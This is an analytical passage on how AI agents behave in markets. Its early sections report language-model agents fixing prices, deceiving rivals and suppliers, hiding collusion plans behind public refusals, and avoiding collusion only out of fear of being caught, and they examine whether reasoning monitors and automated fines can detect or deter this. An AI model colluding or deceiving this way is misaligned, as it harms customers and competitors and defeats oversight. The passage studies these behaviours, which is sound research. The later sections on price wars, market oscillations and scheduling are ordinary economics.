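Agents that can send messages may propose a cartel. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation run by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, each model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a year. Models are ranked by their final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can write to each other.

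Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel in a game against Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In a message to a rival, quoted in the magazine Inc., the model proposed charging $2.50 for soft drinks, crisps and sweets, and $3 for water.

A later game shows why such agreements are unstable. Reece (2026), citing a TechCrunch report, recounts that GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 not to sell drinks for less than $2.15, when all three were paying $1.50 a bottle. Once the others had agreed, GPT-5.6 Sol charged $2.14.

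If 30 customers a day had split evenly among the three machines at $2.15, GPT-5.6 Sol would have made 10 × $0.65 = $6.50 a day. If it had cut its price to $2.14 and all 30 customers had moved to its machine, it would have made 30 × $0.64 = $19.20. The agreement could last only if GPT-5.6 Sol expected undercutting to provoke a costly response.

Models have differed in their willingness to collude. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices in Arena games against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, according to NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally inclined to collude.

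Some of the restraint may depend on the risk of being caught. In an example from *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Opus 4.8 decided not to collude because doing so was "risky and probably against the rules". A model that reasons this way might collude where it expects no penalty.

The newest results on collusion are more reassuring. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 played four Arena games in September 2026 without colluding, although all three deceived suppliers. Four games are too few to rule out collusion by these models, and each set of games involved different rivals, so the results don't establish a trend.

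In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that language-model sellers colluded more when they could talk to each other than when they could not. The tendency to collude also differed between models and changed when the researchers added oversight or pressure from a superior.

### High prices without a threat

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* gives reason for caution about treating high prices and repeated one-cent price reductions as signs of collusion, as Agrawal and colleagues did. It put 11 buyers and 11 sellers in a double auction where they could communicate only through their offers. In theory, each round should produce six trades at $2. Human traders in a classic 1962 experiment averaged $2.03 by the fifth round.

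The language models did worse. In the fifth round, the average price was $2.24 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, $2.13 with GPT-5.4 mini and $1.82 with GPT-5.4. Agents mostly improved their offers by a cent at a time, and many rounds in the GPT-5.4 markets ended before profitable trades had taken place. Those markets averaged only 2.2 to 3.8 trades per round, so both buyers and sellers earned less than they could have.

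*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* warns that an observer who assumed honest traders always reach $2 could mistake Gemini's $2.24 for collusion. But slow bargaining should raise prices whether or not sellers can talk, so it can't easily explain Agrawal and colleagues' main result, which is the difference that messages made.

Tran and Yu developed a more direct test for threats. They copy a running market, force one agent in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compare its rival's next price with the price in the original market. If both agents charge $1.81 and one cuts to $1.63, a rival that also drops to $1.63 has matched the full cut. A seller that only maximises its current profit would match 29 to 44 percent of the cut. The rival's response is therefore evidence of a cartel only if it is stronger than that and the cut loses money for the agent that made it.

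The test worked on agents with known strategies. Q-learning programs responded to a price cut with one 1.3 times as large, as Calvano's results would suggest. Language models that Tran and Yu had told to punish price cuts also did so.

Without such instructions, only one of nine pricing agents, which ran on GPT-5.2, punished price cuts. It matched them in full but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Many of the others followed habits. Tran and Yu multiplied all the prices in the prompt by ten, as if the currency had changed, which should make no difference to a strategic seller. This change altered the relative price level for six of the seven agents tested this way, often because the agents were reacting to the numbers themselves.

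Tran and Yu also trained small models by reinforcement learning, which rewards actions that lead to higher profit. What the models learned depended on their training rival:

| Training rival | Price against a copy of itself | Copy's response to a 10% cut | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | About competitive | None | No clear effect |
| A rival that repeats the agent's last price | Twice the cost | None | Yes |
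| A rival that often undercuts | Usually high, often twice the cost | Matches it in the main example | No, in 4 of 9 training runs |

The second and third models can charge the same prices and earn the same profits, about 1.5 times the competitive level, but only the third can enforce those prices. It learned to match price cuts because that was profitable against the rival it trained with, and matching cuts also kept prices up when it competed against a copy of itself. Even against the copy, cuts of up to 5 percent were profitable.

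These results concern small models in two-seller markets, and the test for prompted agents covers few of the strongest models. They show that high prices alone are poor evidence of a cartel, but they don't rule out that language models can run one. A one-round test could also miss a strategy that punishes only repeated price cuts.

### What an agent's reasoning reveals

Many models write out their reasoning before they choose a price, so a regulator could look for evidence of collusion in that reasoning. Lee and Park tested how well the reasoning matched the agents' behaviour. They compared the factors an agent named with those that predicted its prices, and checked whether it priced as cooperatively or competitively as it claimed.

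Models that accurately described what influenced their prices did not necessarily price competitively. GPT-5 gave the most accurate descriptions, yet with two sellers its collusion score was more than halfway to the monopoly level. Sonnet 4.5 had the highest collusion score and gave less accurate descriptions than most models. But it openly wrote about cooperating, so a regulator who read its reasoning could have found evidence of collusion.

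Lee and Park's evidence supports the conclusion that reading an agent's reasoning is not enough by itself to detect collusion, but not the stronger claim in their title that such monitoring "cannot" detect it. Reading the reasoning can also lead to false accusations. In Tran and Yu's experiments, open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16 percent of their responses, but none of them retaliated when a rival cut its price.

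Messages to competitors can be even less reliable. According to NeuronFeed, Fable 5 refused an invitation to join a cartel, but its private reasoning showed that it planned to match its competitors' prices.

A practical investigation could use the agents' prices and reasoning to choose suspects, then test them with forced price cuts. The test requires copies of the agents and their market. For agents already in use, an investigator may need to build a replica or compare real price cuts across similar markets. Either method would give less certain results.

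### Written bans and automatic fines

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether enforceable rules reduce collusion more than instructions do. They used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms could each make two products. The firms could collude by dividing the market, with each largely leaving one product to its rival. Lin and colleagues (2024) had found that language models did this without exchanging messages.

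The new experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both in identical pairs and in mixed pairs. It had 90 runs with no rules, 90 with a written ban on collusion in the prompt, and 90 with a system called a governance graph. The graph is a public list of the states a firm can be in and the events that move it from one state to another:

1. An ordinary program watches each firm's output for signs that the firms have divided the market or are moving together.
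2. When it finds such signs, it can issue a warning.
3. If the pattern continues, the firm pays a fine of 35, 75 or 100 percent of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200.
4. In serious cases, the firm has to stop production for a few rounds.
5. A firm that returns to competitive behaviour can reduce its fines and regain its normal status.

As with spot checks on dishonest sellers, the penalties have to be large enough to outweigh the gain even though some offenders escape them.

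The graph cut the share of runs with severe collusion from 50 to 5.6 percent. With the written ban, the share was 44.4 percent, which was not a reliable improvement, and GPT-5 Mini's average collusion rating rose. But Keppo and colleagues found that instructions to avoid collusion did affect GPT-5 Mini in their pricing market, so their effect may depend on the wording and the setting.

An important weakness of the result is that the program imposing fines monitored largely the same measures the researchers used to rate collusion. These were how far each firm specialised and how much of each product's output came from one firm. Agents had a direct incentive to improve those numbers and might have found another way to limit competition. The firms' total profits did fall by 16 percent, but part of that drop could reflect the fines.

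The system also intervened often, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one penalty. In a real market, some penalties would probably fall on honest firms, since a company can specialise because it is better at making one product. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set their thresholds using a known competitive outcome, which a real regulator wouldn't know.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) considers how to transfer other measures from human markets to AI agents, including rewards for whistleblowers, audits and changes to market design. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that agents can change identities, which would let them escape fines and bad reputations.

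### Agents that buy computing

Agents that bid for computing collude by keeping their bids low, and the seller loses revenue. Suppose two agents each value a processor-hour at $10, and a first-price auction sells one hour a day with a reserve price of $1. Competition would raise their bids to almost $10, but if they take turns bidding $1, each gains $9 every other day.

When it is its rival's turn to win, an agent could bid $1.01 and gain $8.99. But if the rival then competed on every later day, the agent would lose its future bargains, which are worth about $43 at a discount factor of 0.9. The agent therefore does better to wait its turn.

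In a second-price auction, the agents don't need this threat. The agent whose turn it is bids its full $10 and the other stays out, so the winner pays $1. To cheat, the other agent would have to bid more than $10 and pay $10 for an hour worth $10, so it would gain nothing. Banchio and Skrzypacz found that learning bidders competed in second-price auctions, but that finding doesn't show that the format is safe when agents can agree to take turns.

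Most of the evidence concerns agents that sell, which were studied by Keppo, Lee and Park, Bichler, Tian, Agrawal, Bracale Syrnikov and their colleagues, and by Andon Labs in the Arena games. Banchio and Skrzypacz studied bidders, but their bidders were simple learning programs. None of these experiments had language-model agents bid repeatedly for computing power.

Tran and Yu's second market, in which traders know what an asset is worth and choose how much of it to order, comes closest. Large orders move the price against the traders, so they can earn more if they all order less. With two traders, each orders about a third more when they compete than when they form a cartel, and profits are 12.5 percent higher in the cartel.

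No language model in this market punished a rival for ordering more unless the researchers had told it to. One small model reached cartel-level profits after training against copies of itself, but it ordered the same amounts when it traded alone. Q-learning programs also avoided large orders that would have been profitable, but they had learned to do so from random price movements. The agents in the earlier resale experiment by Gemp and colleagues also had a reason other than collusion to bid low, since a buyer without competitors doesn't need to offer much.

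A provider that sees low bids can't easily tell whether the buyers are colluding, following a habit or simply placing little value on the work. It can limit its losses with a higher reserve price. In the example, a reserve of $6 would cut the gain from each turn from $9 to $4. But an hour would go unsold if nobody valued it at $6 or more, even if supplying it cost the provider much less.

The provider must also decide how much to reveal about past bids. Detailed records help bidders check that the auction is honest, but also help a cartel catch members who bid out of turn. Hiding all the results could increase collusion among agents that learn independently, since Banchio and Skrzypacz found that telling bidders the minimum bid needed to win increased competition. As a compromise, the provider could publish that minimum for each auction and give the full records only to an independent auditor.

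## Oscillating demand, price wars and crashes

Agents that neither collude nor cheat can still make a market useless if they all react to the same outdated information. In the earlier example of two processor pools, one extra request sent 100 agents back and forth between them. The same happens without prices if 100 agents choose between two equally fast servers and each picks the one that had less load in the previous step. A split of 60 to 40 becomes 0 to 100, then 100 to 0, and never settles.

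The swings are smaller if fewer agents move at once. Suppose only 10 percent of the agents on each server reconsider in each step. If they know the load in the previous step, the number of agents on the first server soon stays between about 47 and 53. But if their information is ten steps old, they keep leaving the first server long after it has become the emptier one, and its load swings between about 19 and 81 agents.

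### How delay turns balance into chaos

Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg described this process with an equation in 1988. For two resources, as Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, present it,

rate of change of f = −α × (f − ρ),

where f is the share of agents using the first resource, ρ is the share that would choose it if they all decided now, and α is the rate at which agents reconsider. If 60 percent of agents use the first server but only 40 percent believe it is the better one, f falls. It stops falling when the two shares match.

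The value of ρ depends on how much better one resource looks than the other, which depends on how crowded each one is. Agents' estimates contain random errors, so most agents, but not all, choose the better resource. When their information is up to date and exact, the agents settle where both resources are equally good. Larger errors move the balance towards an even split, even if one resource is faster.

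With a delay, ρ reflects how crowded the resources were some time ago, so agents correct an imbalance that no longer exists and create the opposite one. If the delay is short, each overshoot is smaller than the last. Longer delays can produce regular oscillations or chaos, meaning irregular swings that never settle into a repeating pattern. *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013) notes that simulations by Jeffrey Kephart and colleagues in 1989 agreed with the equation.

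The equation also implies that errors in agents' estimates can keep the system stable. If, near the balance point, one extra agent on a server makes fewer than one other agent change its preference on average, each correction is smaller than the imbalance that caused it, and the swings die out however old the information is. Agents with very precise estimates all respond to the same tiny difference, so more accurate agents can make the system less stable.

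In *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1990), Hogg and Huberman described a way to calm the swings. Agents choose among different strategies, and the highest-earning ones spread through the population. Some strategies use older load figures. Suppose the load rises and falls in a 20-step cycle and the newest figures are 5 steps old. Figures from 20 steps ago are close to the current load because they come from the same point in the previous cycle. An agent that uses them finds the emptier server more often than its rivals do, so others copy it. The agents no longer all move together, and the swings shrink.

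Youssefmir and Huberman give an example with 100 strategies that use information between 5 and 45 time units old. At first, 99 percent of the agents used the newest information, and the load was chaotic. Once agents could switch strategies, the load settled into a steady balance. Wong, Lim and Gao (2005) found in *Effects of Diversity on Multi-agent Systems* that giving agents different initial preferences also reduced this kind of harmful behaviour.

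In simulations with 5,000 agents, however, sudden bursts of instability interrupted the calm. Many mixes of strategies keep the load balanced, and while it is balanced, agents have little reason to prefer one mix to another. The mix therefore drifts at random until it can no longer keep the balance. The swings then return and last until the rewards restore a better mix. In a simulation with three strategies, agents that switched more often recovered from bursts faster but also set them off more often.

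Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2008) point out in *Handling Resource Oscillations Through Selective Misinformation* that the operator of an open market doesn't control how other people's agents choose, so it can't make them diverse. They propose that servers refuse some requests at random, and refuse more when the load is high. The refused agents then try the other server.

In a simulation with 20 agents and two servers, a job took 160 time units on average with current information and 167 with information that was 100 units old. When the servers randomly refused requests, the average fell to 161, but agents had to resend about a third of their requests. In another version, crowding lowered the quality of the service instead of lengthening the wait. Outdated information cut average quality from 9.6 to 7.6, and random refusals restored it to 9.6. But the servers refused two thirds of requests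 and completed about 9 percent fewer jobs than without refusals.

Klein and colleagues reduced this drawback by having a server refuse requests only when its load swung regularly and the other server's load was moving in the opposite direction. If both loads rose, that would mean total demand had grown. The simulated agents did not try to get around refusals, but a real agent could send several copies of every request to improve its chances, which would add to the load.

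### Spawn and the price of an idle workstation

Waldspurger and colleagues, including Huberman, Hogg and Kephart, built Spawn partly to find out whether such swings would appear in a working market. Each idle workstation held a sealed-bid, second-price auction for its next slice of time, typically 60 seconds. Each user's program received a steady income, which it divided among its subtasks. A subtask usually bid all its money on the machine that would be free soonest.

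A program's share of total income largely determined its share of machine time. In a simulation of 64 machines, three programs with incomes in the ratio 3:2:1 got machine time in the ratio 2.95:1.77:1. On six real machines, a new program with 70 percent of total income got about 60 percent of the machine time, but it waited two and a half minutes for its first slice.

Prices generally rose in proportion to the money flowing into the market. When six cents a second flowed into a market of six machines, the price settled at about one cent per machine per second. The average price fluctuated by about 13 percent. When the researchers added a program that doubled the total income, the price doubled within a few auctions. They concluded that even a few participants could produce an identifiable market price.

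The price was much less steady in a single auction held repeatedly. Waldspurger and colleagues simulated three bidders with incomes of $1, $2 and $3 per auction, whose bids rose as they saved. The price averaged $6, the sum of their incomes, but kept swinging between $3 and $8. It was high when two bidders had saved a lot and fell after they spent their savings. The second-price rule does not smooth the price from one auction to the next.

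Because the average price equalled the total income, Waldspurger and colleagues proposed replacing the auction with a sharing rule. Each bidder would get a share of the machine in proportion to its income, and the price would change only when total income did. The price would be steadier, but bidders would lose the incentive to bid truthfully. In Tycoon, which also divided machines in proportion to spending, users could gain by underbidding.

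Spawn's results come from programs that its designers wrote to follow simple bidding rules. The system had no protection against forged money or deliberate cheating. Waldspurger and colleagues warned that people's varied opinions may make human economies more stable than networks of similar programs. That warning applies to markets where many buyers run on the same language model.

### Price wars between pricing programs

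In Spawn, the auction set the price. When sellers set prices themselves, competition can make prices swing even if everyone has current information. *Shopbots and Pricebots* (Greenwald and Kephart, 1999) simulated five sellers of an identical product that cost 0.50 to supply and was worth 1 to each of 1,000 buyers. Three quarters of the buyers bought from the cheapest seller, and the rest picked a seller at random. Each seller's program regularly reset its price to whatever would earn the most if no rival responded.

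The cheapest seller gets 80 percent of the customers, made up of all the bargain hunters and a fifth of the others. Every other seller gets 5 percent. Each program therefore undercuts its cheapest rival by 0.002, and the price falls steadily from 1. But a seller can always earn 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025 per customer in the market by charging 1 to buyers who don't compare prices. The cheapest seller earns that much only if

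0.80 × (price − 0.50) = 0.025,

which gives a price of about 0.531. Below that, undercutting no longer pays, so the next seller to reconsider raises its price to 1. The others follow, and the fall begins again.

These cycles occur only when some buyers compare prices and others don't. If nobody compared prices, every seller would charge 1, and if everybody did, competition would hold the price at cost. Sellers earned about twice as much profit from the cycles as they would have by choosing prices at random in the way game theory recommends. An agent with a fixed budget would be able to afford the same product at one moment but not the next.

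The pricing rule would also let a dishonest seller raise its rivals' prices with a fake listing. If an invented seller advertises the product for 0.53, no real seller can profitably undercut it, so each does best by charging 1. Bargain hunters who order from the invented seller receive nothing, and every real seller they then turn to charges 1, the most they are willing to pay.

Sellers could avoid price wars by using simpler programs, but none has a reason to do so alone. Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald tested one such program in *Dynamic pricing by software agents* (2000). It moves its price a little at a time and reverses direction when its profit falls. In a slightly different market, five sellers using it kept prices high and made profits of 0.0387 each, compared with 0.05 in a perfect cartel. When one seller switched to undercutting the others, it made 0.0690. When all five had switched,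 each made 0.0337, less than when none had.

Among sellers that undercut, the one that changes its price most often earns the most, so Kephart and colleagues expected a race to reprice faster. Each price change requires checking rivals' prices again. If one bookseller checked a million titles a day, and a dozen rivals responded by checking every few minutes, a price-comparison site could receive over a billion requests a day from sellers that never bought anything. Kephart and colleagues suggested charging a fraction of a cent per request, so that sellers would stop checking once the information was worth less than the fee.

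Programs with more foresight shortened the price wars. Two undercutting sellers made 0.0892 each, but two sellers using Q-learning, which takes future profits into account, made 0.1254 and 0.1171. One Q-learning seller cut its price sharply early in each cycle, leading the other to return to the monopoly price of 0.50. Prices never fell below 0.44, which made the market steadier but deprived customers of the bargains at the bottom of the cycle, much as collusion between learning programs did.

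### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell about 700 points and rebounded within 20 minutes, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Flash Crash Panel Meets to Review CFTC-SEC Report* (2010). Staff of two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash. They identified the trigger as one automated sale of $4.1 billion in stock-index futures, which are contracts whose value follows a stock index, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

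The selling program's target was 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. These resales raised the volume, so the selling program sped up. For example, if 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its target for the next would be 900. If resales then doubled the volume to 20,000, the target would rise to 1,800, even though no new investors had arrived to buy the contracts.

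Late price quotes made matters worse. ForexLive (2010) reports that for more than five minutes from 2:44 p.m., the New York Stock Exchange's quotes for 1,665 securities arrived 5 to 20 seconds late, or even later. Traders who compared quotes across exchanges were therefore comparing prices from different times in a fast-moving market.

The selling program was not attacking the market, and the fast traders did not need to coordinate. Kirilenko and colleagues (2017) found that the fast traders kept trading in their usual pattern as prices fell. The crash shows how a rule that looks cautious by itself can become dangerous when other programs change the figure it depends on. An agent told to buy a fixed share of the computing time sold in the previous minute would have the same weakness.

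### Five firms that undercut each other

In 2026, Karten and colleagues tested whether language models would avoid a destructive price war. In one Agent Bazaar market, five firms sell the same product for 365 simulated days. About 30 customers arrive each day, and each compares the prices of a random selection of firms and buys from the cheapest.

Every firm starts with $500 and pays $1 for each unit, $2 a day in overheads, and a 5 percent tax on its cash. It chooses a price and how much stock to buy each day. If its cash falls below zero, it leaves the market permanently.

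When customers compared three firms, 87 percent of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, compared with 67 percent of those run by GPT 5.4 and none of those run by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Customers benefited from the price war only until they no longer had a choice of sellers. Average prices ended up at 3.4 times the unit cost with Gemini, 3.7 times with GPT and 1.9 times with Sonnet.

Bankruptcies generally became more common when customers saw more prices. The reason is clear from how customers divide among five firms that all charge different prices:

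| Firms each customer compares | Cheapest firm | Second cheapest | Third cheapest | Each of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Undercutting brings no extra customers if each customer sees only one price. If customers see all five firms' prices, the cheapest firm gets every sale that day, and the other four pay their overheads with no income. Each firm then has a strong reason to undercut, even when the price is already too low to support all five. If the five firms split sales evenly, each sells six units a day and has to charge about $1.33 per unit to cover its costs before tax.

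The cash tax makes the market unusually harsh. Under the simulation's formula, a firm that neither buys nor sells runs out of money in 51 days, whereas its $500 would last 250 days without the tax. The tax also prevents profitable firms from saving much for a bad month. Real companies with reserves or credit might survive long enough to raise their prices again.

Karten and colleagues then instructed some of the firms to act as "stabilising firms". These firms had to keep their prices above cost, refuse to follow rivals' price cuts, and buy only as much stock as they expected to sell. The stabilising firms also reviewed the past days on which they and the market had done best.

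When customers saw only one price, three stabilising firms out of five were enough to bring bankruptcies down to between 13 and 20 percent with every model. When customers compared three prices, all five firms had to be stabilising to bring Gemini's rate down, and it fell to 7 percent. When customers compared all five prices, more than 65 percent of firms went bankrupt with every model, even when every firm was stabilising. A firm that refuses to sell at a loss can still go bankrupt because it sells nothing.

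The results with GPT also show that a few stabilising firms may not help. When customers compared three prices, the bankruptcy rate with GPT was 67 percent without stabilising firms and above 80 percent with three of them.

These percentages come from only three runs of five firms per setting, so 87 percent means 13 bankruptcies out of 15, and 67 percent means 10. The 15 outcomes are not independent, because one firm's price cuts can bankrupt the other four. Sonnet's perfect record is therefore best read as three markets without a bankruptcy. Even if 60 percent of such markets had at least one bankruptcy, three runs without one would still happen about 6 percent of the time.

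Karten and colleagues achieved a clearer improvement by using reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, against a fixed copy of the untrained model. As the model improved, the number of stabilising firms was reduced, so it had to keep the market stable with less help. The share of firms that survived rose from 21 to 87 percent. Survival also rose among firms without the stabilising instructions, from 0 to 68 percent.

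These training markets lasted only 32 days, and the opponents never learned to exploit the trained firms. The price settled at around $2, twice the unit cost. That is much less than customers paid after the Gemini and GPT markets collapsed, but well above the $1.33 that five firms would need to cover their costs before tax.

Karten and colleagues also ranked models by an overall score. The trained model came first with 0.79, ahead of Sonnet 4.6 with 0.60 and GPT 5.4 with 0.38. One quarter of the score rewards the agents' profits, and another quarter, labelled welfare, measures how many firms survive. A model could therefore score well in the pricing market while its customers paid more than necessary.

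### What it costs to steady a market

The simplest remedy for swings in demand is to make agents react less often. In the example with two servers, the swings became small when only a tenth of the agents moved at a time and those agents had recent information. An operator could do this by limiting how often each agent can switch servers or change its price. But an agent with urgent work may lose more from waiting than it would from the swings. An agent that moves fast also gains the most when the others are slow, so agents have a reason to evade the limit by using several accounts.

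A provider can also smooth its prices, for example with the rule

new price = 0.9 × old price + 0.1 × current market price.

When prices are smoothed, a brief jump in demand has little effect on what buyers pay. But if a lasting shortage raises the market price from $1 to $2, the smoothed price reaches only $1.41 after five updates. Until it catches up, agents want more computing time than the provider can supply, so the provider needs a queue or some other way to choose among them. When Amazon moved to gradual price changes for its spare machines, buyers also lost the ability to outbid others for reliability. Smoothing can also prolong swings, because the smoothed price partly reflects old conditions.

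Trading halts give participants time to check their information. During the Flash Crash, futures prices recovered after a five-second pause in trading, although many individual shares kept falling. A halt in a computing market would be more disruptive, since agents that need processor time would have to stop working. An attacker could also shut out every other buyer by moving the price far enough to trigger a halt.

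Operators that react late can cause swings of their own. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, modelled agents that gain by breaking a rule and an institution that punishes more often when it sees more rule-breaking. If the institution's figures are old, it punishes heavily after most agents have stopped and relaxes after they have started again. Near the balance point, the swings die out only if

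strength of correction × delay < π ÷ 2, or about 1.57.

If the institution's response initially removes excess rule-breaking at a rate of 50 percent a day, for example, its figures can be at most about three days old. If the response is twice as strong, the limit is about a day and a half. An operator with old figures may therefore do better with gradual penalties than with a sudden crackdown.

In Itkin's simulations of rule-breaking among 240 agents, those that reacted immediately to the current level of enforcement were stable when there was no delay, but 96 percent of runs developed large swings when the delay was eight steps or more. Agents with fixed behaviour did not develop these swings. Agents that learned from past punishments were more stable than the reactive ones under long delays, with large swings in 66 percent of runs at a delay of 20 steps, but they were often unstable even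 without a delay. The model does not cover prices, but an operator that imposes halts or fines based on old figures faces the same problem.

Price floors can prevent sellers from undercutting each other into bankruptcy. In Agent Bazaar, a floor at the unit cost of $1 would be too low, because firms also have overheads. A floor of $1.33 would let five firms break even before tax if they shared the customers equally. But it would stop a more efficient firm from passing on its savings to customers, who would pay to keep five firms in a market that might need only three.

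A seller can decide on its own never to sell at a loss, but if competing sellers agree on a price floor, the arrangement resembles a cartel, even if its stated purpose is stability. The stabilising instructions come close to this when all five firms receive them, because each firm learns to hold its price when a rival cuts. Customers who see five sellers charging $2 can't tell whether the floor covers the sellers' costs or protects their profits. The marketplace operator could avoid an agreement among sellers by setting the floor itself, but it would need to know their costs, and sellers who wanted a higher floor would have a reason to overstate them.

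## Central scheduling, internal markets and rules for agent economies

A company that owns its machines can avoid collusion, price wars and false bids by using its own software, called a scheduler, to assign jobs to machines instead of running a market. Most computers work this way, even though Miller and Drexler argued in 1988 that no scheduler could gather everything there is to know about what each job is worth.

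### The cost of trading

Miller and Drexler's reason for not trading everything is that each trade has overhead, an idea that goes back to the economist Ronald Coase. In 1937, Coase asked why firms exist if markets coordinate work so well. Inside a firm, managers mostly give instructions instead of buying each task, which also saves the cost of advertising and establishing trust. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler expected small programs to form "firms" for the same reason.

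Suppose collecting the bids and settling the payment for one request costs 0.2 cents, and ordering requests by bid adds 2 percent to their value. The auction then pays for itself only if the average request is worth more than 10 cents.

Monopoly gives programmers another reason to merge programs instead of letting them trade. Suppose one program holds the only copy of a data table, and each lookup costs it 1 cent. Five client programs value a lookup at 10 cents, and five others value it at 4 cents. The program would make 30 cents (10 × 3) by charging 4 cents and 45 cents (5 × 9) by charging 10, so it charges 10. Five clients then go without a lookup that is worth more to them than it costs to provide. A programmer who owns all the programs can avoid this loss by giving every client free access to the table.

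Miller and Drexler thought nobody had already built a large agoric system because there had been no urgent need. Better programming tools let one person, or a few people who trusted each other, write ever larger programs. Trading was not worth the overhead in small systems, and academics already rewarded useful software with reputation.

Computer networks have since become much larger and more open, but agoric computing has not become the norm, so these reasons can't be the whole explanation. Security is probably part of it, since a program that handles money needs stronger protection than most software has. Programmers' time is also expensive compared with the computing that finer trading would save. And cloud companies' posted prices let customers pay for what they use without bidding.

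In *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* (2005), Shneidman, Ng and colleagues concluded that interest in the pricing schemes of the 1960s had faded because the schemes were complicated and most shared machines had a single owner and cooperative users. They thought markets were better suited to the newer research networks, because these had many owners, had more demand than their machines could meet, and were too large for a committee to choose among projects.

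Several of these researchers also worked on Mirage, and they warned of problems that better auction rules would not solve. A community has to decide whether its market should maximise total value, help small projects or raise revenue. Buyers have to predict how much computing they will need and decide what it is worth. If the market has its own currency, heavy users may run out, hoarders may take money out of circulation, and starting credit for new members may cause inflation. Shneidman and colleagues suggested using real money, although they knew researchers disliked the idea of losing machine time to richer peers.

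AI agents could do much of the predicting and bidding. But people still have to decide what the market is for, and an agent can't bid sensibly unless its principal can tell it how much the work matters.

### Users game schedulers too

Users still have an incentive to cheat when resources are allocated without bids. Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues describe two real cases in *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*. A cloud provider had separate quotas for "map" tasks, which process pieces of a data set, and "reduce" tasks, which combine the results. Some users found the map quota was low, so they ran map work in slots meant for reduce tasks. A search company offered dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for example 80 percent of the time. To reach the target, users added loops that did no useful work.

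Ghodsi and colleagues don't name the companies or say how much computing the users wasted. The cases show that some users game schedulers, but not how often this happens.

A scheduler designed to keep every machine busy is also easy to manipulate. Suppose a cluster has 100 processors and 100 gigabytes of memory, and two users each need 1 processor and 2 gigabytes per task. Memory runs out after 50 tasks, leaving half the processors idle. If one user falsely claims to need 2 processors per task, its tasks appear to use all the processors and memory, so the scheduler favours those tasks.

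### A fair rule for several resources

When users share only processors, a scheduler can give everyone an equal share and reassign whatever a user doesn't need to the others. Nobody gains by asking for more than they can use. The rule is harder to apply when one user mainly needs processors and another mainly needs memory.

Dominant Resource Fairness looks at the resource of which each user takes the largest fraction, called the user's dominant resource. It then gives all users the same fraction of their dominant resources. In the standard example, a cluster has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory:

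| User | Needs per task | Dominant resource | Receives | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-heavy | 1 processor, 4 GB | Memory | 3 processors, 12 GB | 3 |
| Processor-heavy | 3 processors, 1 GB | Processors | 6 processors, 2 GB | 2 |

Each user gets two thirds of its dominant resource. Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, give a short formula for this fraction. They first divide each user's needs, measured as fractions of the cluster, by that user's largest need. The memory-heavy user then needs 1 unit of memory and 0.5 of processors, and the processor-heavy user needs 1 unit of processors and about 0.17 of memory. The formula is

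dominant share = 1 ÷ (the highest total need for any one resource).

The needs add up to 1.5 for processors and 1.17 for memory, so the share is 1 ÷ 1.5, or two thirds. In practice, the scheduler only has to give the next task to the user with the smallest dominant share.

Under this rule, a user who pads a job runs fewer tasks. If the processor-heavy user adds useless loops so that each task takes 4 processors instead of 3, the user still gets 6 processors, but they run only 1.5 tasks instead of 2. Disguising map tasks as reduce tasks would not help either, because the allocation depends on the processors and memory a task uses, whatever its label.

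Ghodsi and colleagues compare Dominant Resource Fairness with a market in which users start with equal shares of every resource and trade at competitive prices. In the example, the market would run about 4.1 memory-heavy and 1.6 processor-heavy tasks, for a total of 5.7 instead of 5. But the processor-heavy user could increase its tasks from 1.6 to 1.8 by falsely claiming to need 2 gigabytes per task instead of 1, which would gain it nothing under Dominant Resource Fairness.

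Parkes and colleagues prove that the rule is also safe against groups of users who coordinate false reports about their needs. The proof assumes that users can run fractions of a task. For tasks that can't be divided, they show that no rule can at once be strategyproof, avoid waste and leave every user at least as well off as an equal split would.

The rule can also greatly reduce total output. Suppose ten users share a cluster. One needs only processors, one needs only memory, and eight need both equally. The rule gives each user a ninth of its dominant resource, for a total of 1.11. Giving all the processors to the first user and all the memory to the second would raise the total to 2 but leave eight users with nothing. With m resources, the rule may achieve only about 1/m of the best possible total. Parkes and colleagues prove that every strategyproof rule has this worst case, as does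 every rule that guarantees users the value of an equal split.

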